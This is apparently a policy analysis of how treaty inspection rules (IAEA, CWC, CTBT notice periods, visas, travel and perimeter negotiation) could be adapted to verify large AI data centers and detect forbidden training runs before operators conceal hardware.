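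When the IAEA wants access to resolve a question or an inconsistency in what a state has reported, it must normally let the state explain before it asks to visit. This rule sets no fixed time for the explanation, and it could lengthen the warning more than any other. The agency can skip this step if it thinks the delay would prejudice the purpose of the visit, but it must still hear the state before drawing conclusions. The United States told the agency that it foresaw no circumstances in which inspectors would need to skip this step on American territory.

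Asking before inspecting is sensible when the most likely explanation is a clerical error, because it can avoid an unnecessary trip. But it also gives the operator warning, and Article 4 doesn't limit how long the exchange of letters may take. An operator asked about an unexplained 200-megawatt load has enough notice to erase evidence of the run, however short the formal notice period is. An AI agreement could let inspectors ask their questions when they arrive at the site, or require the state to preserve its records from the moment it receives a question.

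### Centrifuge halls: notice fitted to concealment time

The reasoning behind notice periods for centrifuge plants is much closer to what a data center would need. These plants enrich uranium by passing it as a gas through thousands of spinning machines, connected by pipes into groups called cascades. They normally make low-enriched fuel for power stations, but an operator could rearrange the cascades to make highly enriched uranium for weapons. Inspectors wanted to see inside the cascade halls, but operators feared that visitors would learn how the centrifuges worked.

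In the early 1980s, countries with centrifuge technology and the inspectorates worked on this conflict together in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), an American contribution, dealt with a plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio. It started from 290 combinations of instruments, locations and inspection goals, discarded the impractical ones, and ended with ten candidate strategies.

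Inspectors inside a hall would look for highly enriched uranium, for unreported equipment that feeds gas into the cascades or draws it off, and for changes to the centrifuges and their connections. Each hall at Portsmouth was to have eight groups of six cascades, with machines and piping so dense that staff could move freely only along the central aisle. Overhead cranes would lift the centrifuges in and out. To hide a rearranged cascade, an operator would have to undo the piping changes in this cramped space.

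The project settled on limited-frequency unannounced access, in which inspectors visit the cascade halls a limited number of times each year, on dates the operator can't predict. The time between request and entry is usually given as two hours. The usual explanation is that an operator can cover sensitive parts in that time but can't restore a rearranged cascade and remove the uranium. This is plausible given the work involved, but it needs checking against the project's final documents before a treaty relies on it. Gordon and colleagues, writing before the project ended, warn that the effectiveness of their strategies was not yet established and that some rested on very preliminary calculations.

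The method for setting a notice period transfers to AI more easily than the period itself. At the faster of the two removal rates estimated earlier, an operator can clear 25 racks an hour. After two hours' notice, inspectors at a site with 5,000 chips would still find 20 of its 70 racks, and after 24 hours they would find none. At a site with 100,000 chips, more than half of the racks would remain after 24 hours. The Hexapartite conclusions likewise covered plants that existed or were firmly planned at the time, and a much larger plant needed a new study. A treaty that sets one notice period for data centers of every size will give the small ones too much notice.

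Gordon and colleagues also considered an arrangement that would need almost no notice. Plant staff would carry sealed instruments through the hall while the inspector waited outside, and the instruments would record where they had been and what they had measured. Because no outsider would enter a sensitive area, the operator would not need to cover anything beforehand. Gordon and colleagues call this the most technologically difficult option and doubt that it is practicable. Still, much of the notice in these regimes gives the host time to hide legitimate secrets, so an AI inspectorate that could take useful readings without entering would have a strong case for shortening it. Suitable instruments for data centers mostly don't exist yet.

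### The CWC's 12 hours

The CWC's 12-hour notice period ends when the inspection team reaches the point of entry. Travel to the site and any dispute over the perimeter come after that, so the CWC's notice period is not necessarily stricter than the IAEA's 24 hours.

The 12-hour rule lets inspectors count their travel time toward the notice period. If the trip from The Hague takes 15 hours, the state need not learn the name of the site until three hours into the journey. The state then has 12 hours' warning of the site, although the decision to inspect was made earlier.

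Twelve hours' notice might be short enough for a chemical plant. But a data center operator could remove 5,000 chips in that time, even at the slower removal rate, and so empty a site of that size before the inspectors got through passport control.

### From the inspectorate to the operator

A treaty notice goes to a government, so a private operator learns of the visit only when officials pass the notice on. The IAEA's guide describes how one country with a large nuclear industry handles a 24-hour notice. A communications center that never closes receives the message, confirms it, and calls the responsible officials, whose phones connect them automatically to a conference call. The officials then notify the contact person that every declared location must name.

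The officials send this person a copy of the notice, including the inspectors' names, and ask about staff, safety equipment and any major event planned for that day. They try to meet the operator 90 minutes to two hours before the visit. Together they may walk through the site and decide which equipment to cover, which computer monitors to turn off and which operations to stop. These preparations are legitimate, but in a data center, stopping an operation could mean stopping the training run that the inspectors came to find, so an AI agreement would need to exclude computing from the operations that may be stopped.

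American law sets different rules for when the government must tell a company about the two kinds of inspection. For complementary access, the Commerce Department's rules (15 CFR part 784) require the government to give the owner or operator written notice as soon as possible after hearing from the IAEA. For CWC challenge inspections, the rules (15 CFR part 717) also require written notice but let the government choose the appropriate time, so it could know about an inspection hours before the company does.

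That discretion is useful if a company is deceiving its own government. Officials could receive 24 hours' notice, arrange the escorts and tell the company only when the inspectors were at the gate. A drafter could also forbid the state to tell the operator more than, say, 30 minutes before arrival. Such a rule would not help if the government is behind the violation or protects the company, because outsiders could not check when officials first contacted the operator. Drafters should therefore assume that a state-run project gets at least the full treaty notice period, while a company whose government wants to catch it gets that much at most.

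On two hours' notice, government officials who aren't already at the site will probably miss the inspection. Under the guide's procedure, it goes ahead without them and the operator is asked for a report afterwards. Some countries' laws require an official to be present at every inspection, and several countries have changed their laws to allow unannounced inspections. For AI, the simplest solution would be for every shift at each large data center to include someone with the legal authority to admit inspectors.

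### Naming the country first

A treaty can also let inspectors name the country first and the site only shortly before they land. The team can then travel, and the host can arrange visas and transport, before the host knows which site it would need to clear of evidence.

Naming the country but withholding the site helps most when concealment would be disruptive. A state that is cheating already knows which site it needs to clean, so it is unsure only whether the inspectors have picked that one. If cleaning up means weeks of lost production, the state may decide to wait and hope they have not. The operator of a forbidden training run would lose so little by pausing that it would be prudent to stop as soon as it heard the country's name. Withholding the site would work better against hidden hardware, since a state would be reluctant to dismantle 1,400 racks without knowing that the inspectors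 were coming to that site.

### Drawing sites at random

If a lottery sends inspectors to a site, the visit doesn't imply an accusation, so the host doesn't lose face and no government has to reveal what its spies know. Random selection also keeps an operator from scheduling violations around the visits. At plants that make nuclear fuel, the IAEA already chooses the dates of some inspections at random and typically gives less than 48 hours' notice, or in some cases less than 24.

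If inspectors visit a data center on random days, *v* times a year on average, the chance that at least one visit falls within a training run of *T* days is 1 − e^(−*vT*/365). The table applies this formula to a 60-day run. It also assumes that the operator hides the run at every visit but has to pause it for three days each time, one for the notice and two for the visit.

| Visits a year | Chance of a visit during the run | Average training time lost |
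|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (the IAEA's average per facility) | 32% | 1.1 days |
| 6 | 63% | 3 days |
| 12 | 86% | 6 days |
| 24 | 98% | 12 days |

Random visits with 24 hours' notice would therefore slow a forbidden run without necessarily exposing it. Even two visits a month would lengthen the run by only about a fifth, and a state might readily accept that delay. The visits would risk exposing the run only if the notice were shorter than the time needed to conceal it, or if evidence survived from earlier weeks. A lottery can also select only from declared data centers, so a regime would still need visits based on suspicion to inspect undeclared ones.

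### Giving no notice

Unannounced inspections give the operator the least time, and the IAEA has used them for years at some declared facilities. The inspectors bring the notice with them to the gate, and a local representative lets them in under a procedure agreed beforehand. The agency first runs trials at each facility, because security guards don't ordinarily admit foreigners without an appointment.

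Unannounced visits can benefit operators too. At some reactors, inspectors used to stay throughout the transfer of spent fuel to dry storage. If the machinery broke down, they went home or waited, sometimes for weeks. The IAEA replaced them with cameras, remote monitoring and unannounced visits, and operators no longer had to hold up routine transfers until an inspector arrived. An AI company might accept unannounced visits more readily if the visits replaced inspectors stationed at the site.

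In practice, "no-notice" inspections often still involve some notice, as the American delegate observed when he described the two-hour custom. Safety briefings, badge checks and locked doors take time even when everyone is willing. Surprise also requires inspectors to move freely, which is hard to arrange at a secret site when the state knows they have just entered the country. A drafter could reasonably demand unannounced visits to declared data centers, but visits to undeclared ones would require the state to agree to open sites it denies having.

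### The warning before the notice

Operators can often guess that a visit is coming. The IAEA states in its guide that a two-hour request is more likely after they have declared important changes to a site, or after the agency has asked for clarification. The agency also gives states a general program of its routine inspections to reduce disruption. A government can also watch for visa applications, hotel bookings and crates of instruments.

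If the agency sends a question ten days before it gives 24-hour notice, the operator has 11 days' warning in practice. Shortening the formal notice to two hours would cut that warning by less than a tenth. Inspectors gain more by preparing in ways that don't give the operator warning. They could keep instruments in the country, hold long-term visas, and travel there often enough that another arrival doesn't signal an inspection.

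The IAEA's two-hour rule applies when inspectors are already on a site for an ordinary reason, so their flight and equipment don't reveal which extra building they will ask to see. An AI inspectorate that regularly visited a country's declared data centers could use those visits the same way. It would need the right to enter any hall on the campus, including those the operator has leased to other companies. Outside companies also control individual buildings at some nuclear sites, and the guide advises operators to arrange access with those companies in advance.

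### What this means for AI proposals

Some AI researchers would prefer to make the notice period less important rather than shorter. Shavit's lottery selects chips instead of dates, and a day's warning doesn't help the operator much if the operator can't erase the snapshots on those chips. The automatic trigger that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would speed up only the request. A draft international agreement on superintelligence has its own 24-hour rule.

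The fuel plants offer a more developed model for random visits. Operators there report their material to the IAEA, normally every day, often through an electronic mailbox that timestamps each entry. They must then keep the reported items available for an agreed period, normally one to three working days. When inspectors arrive on short notice, they compare the items with entries that the operator can no longer change.

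A data center could deposit a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint and log file every day. A fingerprint is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The operator would keep the files themselves for, say, 30 days, and inspectors arriving on 24 hours' notice could ask for any of them. If the operator saved one 16-terabyte checkpoint a day, it would have to store 480 terabytes, which fits on 24 large hard drives. Inspectors could detect tampering during the notice period because the altered file would no longer match its deposited fingerprint. If a file were missing, the operator would have to explain why.

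The scheme fails if the operator never reports the forbidden run, or reports a harmless one in its place from the first day. Inspectors would then need to compare the reports in the mailbox with something the operator doesn't control, such as the site's power consumption or the snapshots on the chips. An undeclared site would have no mailbox, so inspectors would again depend on arriving before the operator could truck the evidence away.

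## Getting inspectors to the site

How soon inspectors arrive depends partly on whether the state completed the necessary paperwork long before it came under suspicion. A team can lose days before it leaves home if it lacks visas or its plane lacks permission to land. The CWC therefore requires its members to make standing arrangements for both. Part II of the Verification Annex, reproduced in OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, contains the rules.

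### Inspectors and their visas

The OPCW sends every member a list of its inspectors' names, nationalities and ranks. Each person on the list counts as accepted unless the state rejects them within 30 days of acknowledging it. The state doesn't have to give a reason. It can still object later, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the OPCW has notified the state of an inspection, the state can't remove anyone from that team.

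A state that has just heard of an accusation can't delay the inspection by rejecting the inspectors, but it could have rejected dozens of them years earlier. The CWC obliges each state to accept enough inspectors for the OPCW to staff and rotate its teams. If a state accepts too few, the director-general can only refer the problem to the Executive Council.

Inspection teams could be harder to staff for AI than for chemical weapons. Nationals of the accusing state and the inspected state may not join a CWC challenge team. If either the United States or China accused the other of a forbidden training run, the same rule would exclude Americans and Chinese, who probably make up a large share of the people with experience of very large clusters. An AI inspectorate would have to train specialists from other countries well before the first inspection request.

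CWC members must issue multiple-entry visas, valid for at least two years, within the same 30 days. The Additional Protocol gives states more time to object, allowing three months to reject an IAEA inspector under Article 11. Under Article 12, a state has one month to issue a visa on request. The visa must be valid for at least one year, according to NTI (2021).

### Airports and aircraft

Each CWC member designates points of entry, and a team must be able to reach any site in the country from at least one of them within 12 hours. If scheduled airlines can't get the team there in time, the team may charter a plane. Members therefore have to give the OPCW a standing diplomatic clearance number, which permanently authorizes such flights. The CTBT has similar rules (CTBTO, 2023).

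| Arrangement | CWC | CTBT |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reject a newly listed inspector | 30 days | 30 days |
| Delay before a later objection takes effect | 30 days | 30 days |
| Time to issue visas | 30 days after acknowledging the list | 48 hours after an application, or on arrival |
| Longest journey from the nearest point of entry | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Delay before a change of entry points takes effect | 30 days | 30 days |
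| Flight plan for a chartered plane | 6 hours before departure | 6 hours before departure |
| State's approval of that plan | 3 hours before departure | 3 hours before departure |

The flight-plan rule gives the state a separate warning. The plan must identify the plane as an inspection aircraft and be filed at least six hours before the plane leaves the last airfield before entering the country's airspace. On a ten-hour nonstop flight, the government would know at least 16 hours before landing that inspectors were coming, though not which site they wanted to see. The team could reduce this to seven hours by stopping in a neighboring country an hour's flight away. If a drafter cut the notice period to two hours but kept the flight-plan rule, the state would still get more than six hours' warning whenever the team chartered a plane.

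A CWC request must name the arrival airport and the size and type of the site, and the choice of airport can also reveal the site's location. A country may have several designated airports but only one very large data center near any of them. An AI agreement could let the accuser share these details only with the inspectorate until the team is about to land.

Many states have not made the arrangements that the CWC requires. The OPCW gives the position of its 193 members at the end of May 2025:

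- 144 had issued or promised two-year visas, or did not require visas from inspectors carrying a United Nations travel document. Another 29 had issued visas for a year or less, and 20 had sent no usable information.
- 142 had given information about their points of entry, and 51 had yet to designate any.
- 51 had provided a permanent clearance number for aircraft and 15 provided one each year. Another 28 had explained how to get one quickly, which leaves 99 that had done none of these.
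- 86 had settled which radio frequencies inspectors could use, or how to obtain them quickly, and 107 had no record on file.

Only about a third of members had provided a clearance number the OPCW could use immediately. The OPCW warns that these gaps could seriously affect its ability to respond promptly. It wants members to agree to supply aircraft at short notice, especially for places where conflict limits commercial flights, and suggests they waive visas for challenge inspections. An AI agreement could make these arrangements a condition of joining, so a state would have to issue the visas and clearance numbers before it received any benefits.

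### Checking the equipment

At the point of entry, the inspected state may examine the team's equipment while inspectors watch. CWC inspectors can bring only items of types that member states have approved, and the OPCW attaches documents and devices that authenticate each item. The state may exclude anything that lacks these or doesn't match its description. The check doesn't extend any other deadline, so the state can't use a suspicious instrument as a reason to hold the whole team at the airport.

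This works well enough for a gas detector. A data center operator would have more reason to worry, because a device that plugs into its network could copy trade secrets or install malicious software. Nobody can rule this out by looking at the device from the outside, and customs officers can't test complicated electronics in an afternoon. Inspectors could bring two identical devices and let the host pick one to take apart later. They could also let the host examine equipment at length, then keep it sealed in the country. If the host still excluded a device, inspectors could ask to use equipment at the site, which the CWC obliges the state to provide as far as it can, but they would then have to trust the operator's instruments.

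### The CTBT's nine days

Under the CTBT, which requires a vote on each inspection and has inspectors search open country, work at the inspection area can begin as late as nine days after the request. The team has six days to reach the point of entry and up to three more to start work.

| Step | Limit in the treaty | Latest hour after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Director-general acknowledges the request | 2 hours | 2 |
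| Director-general passes it to the accused state | 6 hours | 6 |
| All member states receive it | 24 hours | 24 |
| Accused state answers questions | 72 hours after receiving them | 78, if they came with the request |
| Executive Council votes | 96 hours | 96 |
| Accused state gets formal notice of the inspection | At least 24 hours before planned arrival | 120 |
| Team reaches the point of entry | 6 days | 144 |
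| Team and equipment reach the inspection area | 36 hours after arrival | 180 |
| Inspection work begins | 72 hours after arrival | 216 |

The formal 24-hour notice matters little here, because the accused state sees the inspection request within six hours, and the request includes the estimated coordinates of the explosion and a map of the proposed inspection area. If every later step takes as long as the treaty allows, the state has 210 hours' warning, or almost nine days, before inspectors start work. Even the slower removal crews assumed earlier could clear every rack in a 100,000-chip data center in that time, with about two hours to spare.

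Equipment causes part of the delay. The inspectors have to find the site of an underground explosion in an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers, which may have no roads, buildings or electricity. The treaty limits the team to 40 people in the country at a time, except during drilling, but they need far more equipment than they can carry.

Suppose a real inspection needed 150 tonnes of equipment, as the rehearsal in Namibia did. If a large cargo plane carries 100 tonnes and a truck carries 20, the team needs two flights and eight trucks. If the equipment is packed in 50-kilogram cases, ten customs officers spending two minutes on each case need ten hours to get through all 3,000. The team then has to drive to the area and set up a base with its own power and laboratory. Limits of 36 hours for transport and 72 hours for starting work are reasonable for an operation of this size. The inspection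 can then last 60 days, or up to 130 with an extension.

But the vote on whether to inspect can take 96 hours, or four of the first six days, although the inspectorate packs in the meantime. Because approval takes 30 of the 51 votes, 22 members can stop an inspection by voting against it, abstaining or staying away. Under the CWC, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The Council has 41 members, so it takes 31 votes to stop an inspection, and the team can prepare while the members deliberate.

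A data center inspection would need little of this equipment. If an inspector takes five minutes to examine a rack and count its chips, ten inspectors could cover 1,389 racks in about 12 hours, and the team and its luggage would fit on an ordinary flight. An AI agreement that copied the CTBT's six days would adopt a timetable designed for field expeditions. One that copied the vote could give the operator about 90 hours' warning before anyone had approved the inspection.

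### What the OPCW has rehearsed

The CWC requires the inspection team to arrive in the minimum time possible, as long as the state gets its 12 hours' notice. It doesn't set a number of hours for the team to assemble and travel, and there is little public evidence of how long this takes in practice.

Several countries have held trial inspections, some with OPCW staff taking part. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, names eight of these countries, including Brazil, India, Britain and the United States. All the trials used teams of about ten people. Tucker warns that a major military or industrial site could need a much larger team, which would create logistical problems that nobody had examined closely.

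Twenty-eight experts discussed a hypothetical case in which the OPCW wanted to send 30 inspectors to a suspected chemical plant. Two airlines flew there daily with ten free seats each, and no charter plane was available for a week, so the last ten inspectors would have arrived a day after the first 20. The numbers are assumptions, but the case shows how a team that is ready to leave can still lose a day because there aren't enough seats.

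Since then the OPCW has formed a core team of inspectors and other staff for non-routine missions (OPCW, 2020). OPCW (2022) reports that real missions helped the organization fix problems with deploying at short notice, and that it has focused on small, well-trained teams. A small team is easier to book on a flight, and it probably suits a data center better than a chemical complex.

The recent exercises mostly cover what happens after inspectors arrive. In December 2024, ten people in the Czech Republic practised setting up a mobile laboratory and preparing and analyzing samples. Other courses covered interviewing, negotiation and commanding a deployed team. The OPCW says it keeps equipment ready to deploy within the treaty's deadlines and staffs an operations room around the clock, but its 2025 update doesn't state how long it takes to assemble a team or move it to another country. A useful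 exercise for an AI inspectorate would measure how many hours pass between an unexpected phone call and the first inspector's arrival at the site's fence.

### A journey from The Hague, hour by hour

Without published times, a drafter has to make assumptions. Suppose inspectors leave The Hague for an undeclared data center five hours' drive from the nearest point of entry. The clock starts when the director-general orders them to go.

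In the fast case, the team is on call with its equipment packed and a chartered plane waiting. It files the flight plan at once, leaves six hours later, and flies nonstop for ten hours. The host accepts the requested perimeter, clears people and equipment in two hours, and drives the team straight to the site. In the slow case, the team needs 12 hours to get ready and waits another 12 for airline seats. The journey takes 16 hours with a connection, and the host then uses all the time the CWC allows. In both cases, the host learns the site's name 12 hours before the team lands.

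| Event | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Order to leave | Hour 0 | Hour 0 |
| Team and equipment ready | Hour 4 | Hour 12 |
| Departure | Hour 6 | Hour 24 |
| Arrival at the point of entry | Hour 16 | Hour 40 |
| Arrival at the perimeter | Hour 23 | Hour 76 |
| Host learns the site's name | Hour 4 | Hour 28 |
| Warning before inspectors reach the perimeter | 19 hours | 48 hours |

In 19 hours, the faster removal crews could clear 475 racks, about a third of the racks at a site with 100,000 chips. In 48 hours, they could clear 1,200 racks, or 86% of the total. Either period would be long enough to empty a site with 5,000 chips.

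In the fast case, the flight adds no warning time because its ten hours fit inside the 12-hour notice period. The two cases differ only in the time on the ground after landing. Under the CWC, the host must help a routine inspection team reach the site within 12 hours of arrival. Special rules for challenge inspections allow 24 hours for most declared sites and 36 hours for undeclared sites, which arouse the most suspicion. These limits are longer partly because the two sides may need to negotiate the perimeter.

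Changing this rule would shorten the slow case far more than a faster flight would. If the host had to leave the airport with the team within two hours of landing, the inspectors would reach the perimeter 29 hours earlier and could watch the gates while they argued about the boundary. Naming the site only when the team lands would save another 12 hours and leave the host with seven hours' warning.

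### Starting closer to the site

An inspectorate can also reduce travel by basing its inspectors closer to the sites. For example, the IAEA has regional safeguards offices in Toronto and Tokyo. Under the CWC, basing inspectors closer would get them there sooner after a request but would not reduce the host's warning, because the 12-hour minimum notice applies however near they are.

The next table assumes an agreement with no minimum notice. The flight-plan rule still applies, and the inspectors name the site only when they set out by road. The host's drivers need to know the destination at that point, because the host provides the transport, as under the CWC.

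| Where inspectors start | Time from order to gate | Warning that a team is coming | Warning of which site |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, by charter | 23 hours | 23 hours | 5 hours |
| Regional office, 3 hours' flight away | 16 hours | 16 hours | 5 hours |
| Office in the inspected country | 6 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Lodgings beside the site | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |

A regional office would do little to help catch a forbidden run, because the operator could stop it long before either team arrived. An office in the country is more useful because its staff don't have to fly in. But the host can watch the office, and five hours is still enough for a fast crew to empty a 5,000-chip site. Inspectors could save more time by driving themselves, with an escort following.

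Resident inspectors live at or beside the place they inspect. Under the missile treaty, Americans did this at Votkinsk, and the Soviet Union had the same right at a plant in Magna, Utah. Residents at a data center could walk into a hall within minutes, though an operator could still halt a run before they arrived. They would notice if crews started removing racks, and they would learn what normal operation looked like, which a visiting team can't do in a few days.

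The main cost of resident inspectors is staff. Keeping two inspectors on duty at all times takes 336 working hours a week, which is more than eight full-time jobs, or about ten after allowing for holidays and illness. Fifty large data centers would therefore need about 500 resident inspectors. An inspectorate would probably also want to rotate them, because inspectors who live beside a company for years may become too friendly with its staff.

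Monitoring with instruments takes fewer people. At declared chemical weapons sites, the OPCW may install continuous monitoring equipment and keep a sealed container of photographs and plans there for later visits. If the equipment detects an anomaly that the OPCW can't resolve, the OPCW must establish the facts immediately, with an on-site inspection if necessary. This is a precedent for the automatic trigger that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose for AI. But under the same rules, a team from abroad must give at least 24 hours' notice before it lands. The AI proposal would need to avoid this delay, because instruments work best when someone nearby can respond to an alarm.

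AI companies have started to promise something like resident inspection. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match this. Outsiders who already work inside a company don't need to travel to the site, so they could raise an alarm much sooner than a foreign team.

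Unlike treaty inspectors, embedded evaluators would be there because of a company's voluntary pledge, and no state would have a legal duty to admit them or let them report to a foreign inspectorate. A government running a secret project would be unlikely to invite them. A treaty could give evaluators a right of entry that the company couldn't withdraw, but it would also have to protect them from dismissal and specify whom they should contact if they saw something suspicious.

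## Drawing the perimeter around a single site

Inspectors who reach a site quickly still have to settle where it ends before they can go inside. Under the CWC, they do this by agreeing on a perimeter with the inspected state. Outside that line, they may watch traffic and take samples only in a strip up to 50 meters wide, and any directional instruments must point inward. The state must give them access inside the perimeter, though the two sides negotiate how much. It doesn't have to give them any access beyond the strip, so that inspection can't cover a building outside the perimeter.

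Without a fixed perimeter, the two sides could spend the inspection's 84 hours arguing over one building after another, and nobody would know which gates to watch in the meantime. At a data center, the perimeter is mainly useful for monitoring whether chips, racks and other hardware leave, because an operator can send a model checkpoint out by cable.

### The line the accuser asks for

The rules are in paragraphs 7 to 21 of Part X of the Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces. The accusing state must describe the site as precisely as it can, with a diagram tied to a reference point and, if possible, coordinates to the nearest second. A second of latitude is about 31 meters, precise enough to pick out a large building.

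The requested perimeter must run at least 10 meters outside any building or other structure. It may not cut through an existing security fence or wall, and it must run at least 10 meters outside any that the accuser wants to include. If the accuser breaks these rules, perhaps because it has only an old satellite picture, the inspection team redraws the perimeter.

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, a US government commentary, explains the 10-meter margin. The inspected state must give access inside the requested perimeter but can keep inspectors out of particular buildings there. If the accuser could draw the perimeter along a building's outer wall, the building would be the whole site, and the accuser might be able to force entry. The margin ensures that the state can always admit inspectors inside the perimeter without letting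 them into a building.

This rule would be awkward for data centers that rent space to several companies. An accuser that suspects one tenant on one floor would have to draw its line around the whole building. The other tenants' secrets would give the state a legitimate reason to restrict access. Drafters could let the line follow interior walls, but that would remove the protection the 10-meter distance provides.

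The accuser can withhold the exact perimeter at first, because it has to supply a diagram of the requested perimeter only if possible. In the hypothetical case that Tucker's experts discussed, the notice gave the name and coordinates of a chemical complex, and the team leader provided the perimeter after landing. On a large data center campus, the operator would not know at first which halls interested the inspectors, although an operator running a forbidden cluster could make a good guess.

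### The line the state can offer instead

If the state can't accept the requested perimeter, it must propose an alternative that contains all of it. A state can therefore enlarge the area but can't cut a building out of it. The alternative should follow the requested line closely and normally run near the surrounding security barrier, if there is one. The state should show the connection by at least two of these means:

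- The alternative doesn't take in a significantly larger area.
- It runs at a short, uniform distance from the requested perimeter.
- At least part of the requested perimeter is visible from it.

These tests contain no numbers, so they give the state a lot of latitude, especially around a small site. Suppose the suspect building is 50 meters square, which is more than enough for 5,000 chips, and the accuser requests a perimeter 10 meters out. That perimeter encloses about half a hectare. If the state offers a square perimeter 100 meters further out, the area grows to 7.3 hectares, or 15 times as much. The state could still claim to meet two of the three tests, because the distance is uniform and the requested perimeter is in view. Around a site 500 meters square, the same 100-meter extension would only double the area.

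The state has a binding duty to include the whole requested area in its alternative perimeter, but the rest of the paragraph covers only what the state "should" do. The US commentary concludes that the state can ultimately draw the line wherever it likes, as long as the requested area is inside. It predicts that the alternative will be close to the requested perimeter in almost all cases, but no state has ever had to draw one in a real inspection.

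This matters most for a data center on a military base. The accuser may request a perimeter around a single building within the base, since the requested perimeter only has to avoid cutting through fences. The inspected state could then offer the base's outer fence as the alternative perimeter, citing the rule that an alternative should normally run close to the security barrier. Inspectors would then start their work at that fence, which could be three kilometers from the chips.

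### Why a state would want a larger area

Tucker's experts gave two reasons for enlarging a perimeter. A larger one keeps inspectors further from sensitive buildings while they wait outside. It also spreads the search over more places where things taken from the buildings under suspicion could be hidden. Inspectors who don't know which building matters then face a "needle in the haystack" problem.

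American drafters had a further reason, the constitutional limit on searches of private property. If the perimeter runs along a public road, inspectors can stand beside it without entering private land. In the hypothetical case, the state moved its line out to a highway and a railroad, so most of the inspectors' strip fell on public rights of way.

At a data center, distance would also weaken any signals inspectors could measure from outside. At the requested perimeter, they could stand 10 meters from the wall. If the line were 100 meters further out, they would be 110 meters away, and a sound or radio signal spreading evenly from a single point would be about 120 times weaker. Signals from a large building fade more slowly, but a team trying to learn from fan noise or heat would still want to be close.

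A wide gap between the two lines could also let the state move equipment without having to record it. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the state's duty to record vehicles leaving the requested perimeter ends when the inspectors take over, and they may be standing at the outer line. A forklift could then carry racks from the suspect hall to a warehouse between the lines. The faster crews assumed earlier could clear 70 racks in under three hours. Once inside, the inspectors would be entitled to access to the warehouse too, but they would have to think of looking there. An AI agreement could prevent this by requiring cameras at the requested perimeter until the inspectors enter.

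A larger area can sometimes help the inspectors, because a perimeter along a road may have fewer gates to watch than one that winds between buildings. In the hypothetical case, the team leader could accept an alternative perimeter that made the exits substantially easier to monitor, provided it didn't materially reduce the team's ability to inspect. Some disputes are only about maps. A faxed map may not show which side of a road the line follows, and the experts treated clarifying this as separate from proposing an alternative perimeter.

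### The clock, hour by hour

Once the team lands at the point of entry, the state has 24 hours to accept the requested perimeter or propose another. Any talks at the airport must end by the same deadline, so a state that submits its alternative in the last minute leaves no time to discuss it there.

The inspectors must be at a perimeter by hour 36. The state may start driving them there as early as hour 12, which is 12 hours before the 24-hour limit expires, so a journey to a remote site can take up to 24 hours. If the two sides still disagree on arrival, they can negotiate at the alternative perimeter for another 72 hours, until hour 108. Adding the minimum notice of 12 hours gives the 120-hour total stated earlier.

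| Latest time for each step at an undeclared site | Hours after landing | Hours after a 12-hour notice |
|---|---|---|
| State learns which site | −12 | 0 |
| Team lands | 0 | 12 |
| State accepts the requested perimeter or offers another | 24 | 36 |
| Team reaches the final or alternative perimeter | 36 | 48 |
| Talks at the perimeter end | 108 | 120 |
| Team gets access inside the requested perimeter | 108 | 120 |
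| Inspection ends, unless the state agrees to extend it | 192 | 204 |

The total can exceed 120 hours because the 12 hours' notice is a minimum. If the OPCW gave a day's notice, the total would be 132 hours.

The 72 hours for perimeter talks run from the team's arrival at the site, while the 108 hours for opening the site run from its landing. A state that gets the team to the site at hour 20 must therefore finish the talks by hour 92, but it still has until hour 108 to let the inspectors in.

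### The shorter clock for declared facilities

A state that has declared a facility has already given the OPCW its boundary. If the requested perimeter fits inside that boundary, the declared boundary becomes the final perimeter without negotiation. The team must reach this perimeter within 24 hours of landing. For most declared facilities, the briefing and the discussion of the inspection plan can then take no more than three hours. With 12 hours' notice, the state therefore has at most 12 + 24 + 3 = 39 hours before the inspection starts.

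| Type of facility | Team at the perimeter (hours after landing) | Access (hours after landing) | Access (hours after notice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most declared facilities | 24 | 27 | 39 |
| Declared sites that developed chemical weapons | 24 | 36 | 48 |
| Undeclared sites, and declared plants making ordinary organic chemicals | 36 | 108 | 120 |

The US commentary says the 39 hours were meant to keep notice for a challenge inspection from exceeding notice for a routine one. Routine inspections of the same kinds of facility come with 39 to 123 hours' notice. If the rule had allowed more time, a state accused of cheating at a declared plant could have had longer to prepare than one that nobody suspected.

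Anyone drafting an AI agreement could easily miss the rule in the last row of the table. Plants that make organic chemicals outside the treaty's control lists must be declared, but challenge inspections of them follow the slow timetable because negotiators judged these plants less risky. The fast timetable also covers only the declared plant, not the larger complex around it. If the accuser asks for an area significantly larger than the declared one, the ordinary perimeter rules apply.

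An operator can switch the same chips between training and ordinary cloud computing in minutes, so it would be a mistake to copy this arrangement by reserving the fast timetable for data centers declared as training sites and leaving cloud computing on the slow one. It would be safer to put every declared cluster above a certain size on the fast timetable, with a registered perimeter that includes all the halls on the campus.

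Even 39 hours is a long time for an operator with trucks ready. The inspectors may not reach the gate until 36 hours after the notice, and by then the faster crews could have removed 900 of the 1,389 racks at a 100,000-chip site.

### What the 108 hours measure

The treaty's 108-hour deadline is for letting inspectors into the area inside the perimeter, though people often take it to be the time inspectors need to reach the perimeter. The US Commerce Department's 2006 bulletin on OPCW challenge inspections is easy to misread this way, because one passage speaks of access "to the requested perimeter" within 108 hours, where the treaty says "within" the perimeter. The bulletin's own timetable has inspectors at the perimeter of an undeclared site by hour 36.

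The misreading makes the CWC look worse than it is, since inspectors can spend up to 72 hours watching the exits and taking samples before they enter. But it can be close to right if the state insists on a distant alternative perimeter. The inspectors then wait there, and may not reach the requested perimeter until hour 108.

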